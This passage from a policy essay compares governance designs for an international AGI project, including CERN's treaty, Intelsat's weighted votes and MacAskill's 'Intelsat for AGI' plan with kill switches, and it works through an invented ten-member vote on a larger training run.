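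### One Western project or several

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) considers a narrower merger of Western AGI development into one project, probably with heavy involvement by the American government. A single project would give spies fewer targets and might end the race among Western companies. Its effect on China is harder to predict, because a larger American lead could reduce the pressure to rush or frighten China into going faster. The project might also innovate less than several competing ones.

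Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether the merger would be good overall, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They advise people to design good versions of both outcomes before campaigning for a single project.

Their reasoning applies only partly to MAGIC. A worldwide treaty that included China would settle their uncertainty about the race in MAGIC's favour. But their argument about power is stronger against MAGIC than against the merger they studied, because a Western project would have Chinese laboratories as a counterweight and MAGIC would have none.

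### What CERN's treaty would add

Hausenloy and colleagues compare MAGIC to CERN, and "CERN for AI" has since become a common slogan. CERN's founding treaty covers several points that the MAGIC proposal leaves open. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, a Council of member states makes the main decisions, and each state has one vote. The Council can appoint or dismiss the Director-General by a two-thirds majority of all members. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

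The treaty also limits what CERN may build. It lists the main machines by their energy, such as a proton synchrotron of about 300 gigaelectronvolts. A new programme, or a change to an existing one, needs the approval of two-thirds of all members. A treaty for MAGIC could likewise list each training programme by its size in FLOP, so that the director could not order a larger run without a vote.

Each country's contribution to CERN depends on its national income. Richer members have sometimes sought influence in proportion to what they pay, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these attempts have largely failed. But CERN's scientists could not give any member a decisive military or economic advantage. A government that paid for 40 per cent of MAGIC would have a much stronger reason to keep pressing for influence.

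Other parts of CERN's treaty would not suit MAGIC, such as the duty to make results generally available. A new country can join CERN only if every member agrees. Under the same rule, one state could keep a country out of MAGIC, breaking MAGIC's promise to admit everybody. The treaty also provides for legal immunity for CERN's leaders and staff, as is usual for international organisations. If MAGIC's leaders had the same immunity, a national court might be unable to try them for misusing MAGIC's systems, so MAGIC's treaty would need to create another court that could.

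### Intelsat's weighted votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends a different precedent. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. The system covered every continent by 1969, in time for the moon landing broadcast. An American company, COMSAT, managed it at first, and private contractors built the satellites.

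Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the system. The negotiators estimated that use from international telephone traffic, but they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States received 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of them, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days.

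Those figures were carefully chosen. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them, which left the Europeans with 31.4 per cent. Voting together, the Europeans could delay a satellite contract for two months, but after that the United States and those three countries could approve it without them.

The United States had also promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat. Under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), each government has one vote in an Assembly, which considers general policy and decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. A separate Board represents investors according to their shares, and neither body may interfere with the other's powers.

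### A vote on a larger training run

The choice of rule would matter most when MAGIC considered training a much larger model. In an invented example, MAGIC has ten members and is considering a run with ten times the compute of any previous one. The United States has 60 per cent of the investment, China 12, Japan 8, Germany 5, Britain 4, France and South Korea 3 each, Canada and India 2 each, and Singapore 1.

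If the United States, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada voted for the run and the other five members voted against it, the motion would fail under CERN's rule for new programmes, which requires seven of the ten votes. It would pass under Intelsat's 1964 rule, which requires the votes of the United States plus 12.5 percentage points from other members, because the other four supporters have 17 points between them. If only the United States opposed the run, the motion would pass by nine votes to one under CERN's rule, but the United States could block it alone under Intelsat's.

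| Rule | What the run needs | Can the US block it alone? | Smallest group of others that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, new programme | 7 of 10 members | no | any 4 |
| Intelsat, 1964 | US plus 12.5 points | yes | 4, including China, Japan and Germany |
| Intelsat, after 60 days | US plus 8.5 points | yes | 5, including China, Japan, Germany and Britain |
| MacAskill's plan, US share 52% | over half of the votes | yes | none |

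CERN's rule is the best of these for people who worry mainly about a reckless increase in scale, since any four states can block such an increase. It is also the rule the United States is least likely to accept. Under any of these rules, a country with most of the chips on its territory could ignore a vote it lost.

The founding members of MacAskill's plan, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI", would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains the full plan and a draft treaty. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and which company should do the work. A larger training run is not on the list, so the United States could approve one alone. The allies would have the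 most influence earlier, when the members agreed on a responsible scaling policy by a two-thirds vote. If that policy were vague, the allies could do little later.

The draft is also unclear about whether two-thirds means two-thirds of the voting equity or of all the equity. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders 15 per cent together and countries in good standing 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale, and companies could buy it but not vote with it. If companies bought all of it and only voting equity counted, the American share would be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, enough to take every major decision alone. If all the equity counted, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, and without help from newer members almost any one of them could block a decision. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds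 of the founders, which would stop the United States from deciding alone, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

In addition to votes, MacAskill would place half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. With a switch, they can stop a government that no court could, but they might also threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In a milder version, each founding country would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

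Some of MAGIC's supporters would also reject this plan because it would ban unapproved training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's proposed limit, and would fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks a project far ahead of its competitors could pause when it mattered without losing its lead. MAGIC's proposers would rather not build the larger models until they knew how to make them safe.

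### The alternative to a monopoly

MAGIC's defenders can accept much of this criticism and still argue that the alternative could be worse. Hausenloy and colleagues were comparing MAGIC with a small group of companies that developed AI behind closed doors, where most countries had no say. If one of those companies reached AGI first, or the American government took over its work, power would be just as concentrated, and other countries would not have even an imperfect treaty to appeal to. The American officials behind Intelsat reasoned similarly, believing that without it the telephone company AT&T would own a satellite monopoly that served only rich countries.

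Forethought compares an international project with three alternatives. Several countries could restrain one another better than a purely American project could restrain itself, but there would be more bureaucracy and more people who might leak secrets. Compared with regulated private companies, an international project would reduce racing but make abuse of power easier. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate but harder to set up, and it could stall in the Security Council. MAGIC is closest to the UN-led project, since it would be open to all countries and might have both the United States and China among its champions.

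The defenders' reply is strong against a single American project but weaker against several competing companies, because they limit one another in ways that a treaty would have to replace. Customers can switch suppliers, courts can hear claims against a company, and an unhappy scientist can join a competitor, which MAGIC's non-compete clauses would prevent. Governments have done little to disperse control of AI development. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single institutional solution had faded by March 2024, and many people expected a set of overlapping institutions. Overlapping regulators may supervise AI companies well, but they do not change who owns the models.

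The comparison depends largely on whether the market will stay competitive. Forethought's note extrapolates from current trends that the largest training run will cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which few organisations could afford. If costs do rise that far, the private alternative will be close to a monopoly anyway. The comparison depends just as much on how far ahead the leading developer gets. If the first company to automate AI research pulls far ahead, its competitors will no longer restrain it, and the case for an international project will be stronger. If others keep catching up within months, a treaty would create a concentration of power that might not otherwise exist. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote his plan, partly because he now thinks it more likely that the leap from automating AI research would be fairly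 small. He also gives more weight to the possibility that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

Intelsat's history gives defenders of a single laboratory a little support. Its members took most decisions unanimously, and the United States accepted a much smaller share of the votes in the permanent agreement. But satellites could not have made the United States immune to its allies' objections, and by the 1970s domestic satellite systems were competing with Intelsat. A better test would be whether a leading government allows foreign inspectors or a foreign kill switch in its data centres while AI is still weak enough that the government could change its mind. A government that refuses then is unlikely to agree later, when it has more to lose.

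### The consortium's smaller monopoly

The evaluators' consortium could also have a monopoly. It might decide which organisations may test frontier systems, limit their number, assign the work and set the prices. If governments required a certificate before release, its members could delay any company's model, and a faction that controlled the consortium could favour one developer over another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have not settled its voting rule. A bad standard could also spread to every country that relied on the consortium, and there might be nobody else looking for a danger that its tests missed.

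A consortium of risk evaluators would have much less power than a single exclusive laboratory, because it would own no models and could not stop others from studying the systems it had approved. A government that lost confidence in it could recognise a different certifier without building its own AI laboratory. This would work only if other competent evaluators still existed, which is a reason for the consortium not to keep the number of certificates too low.
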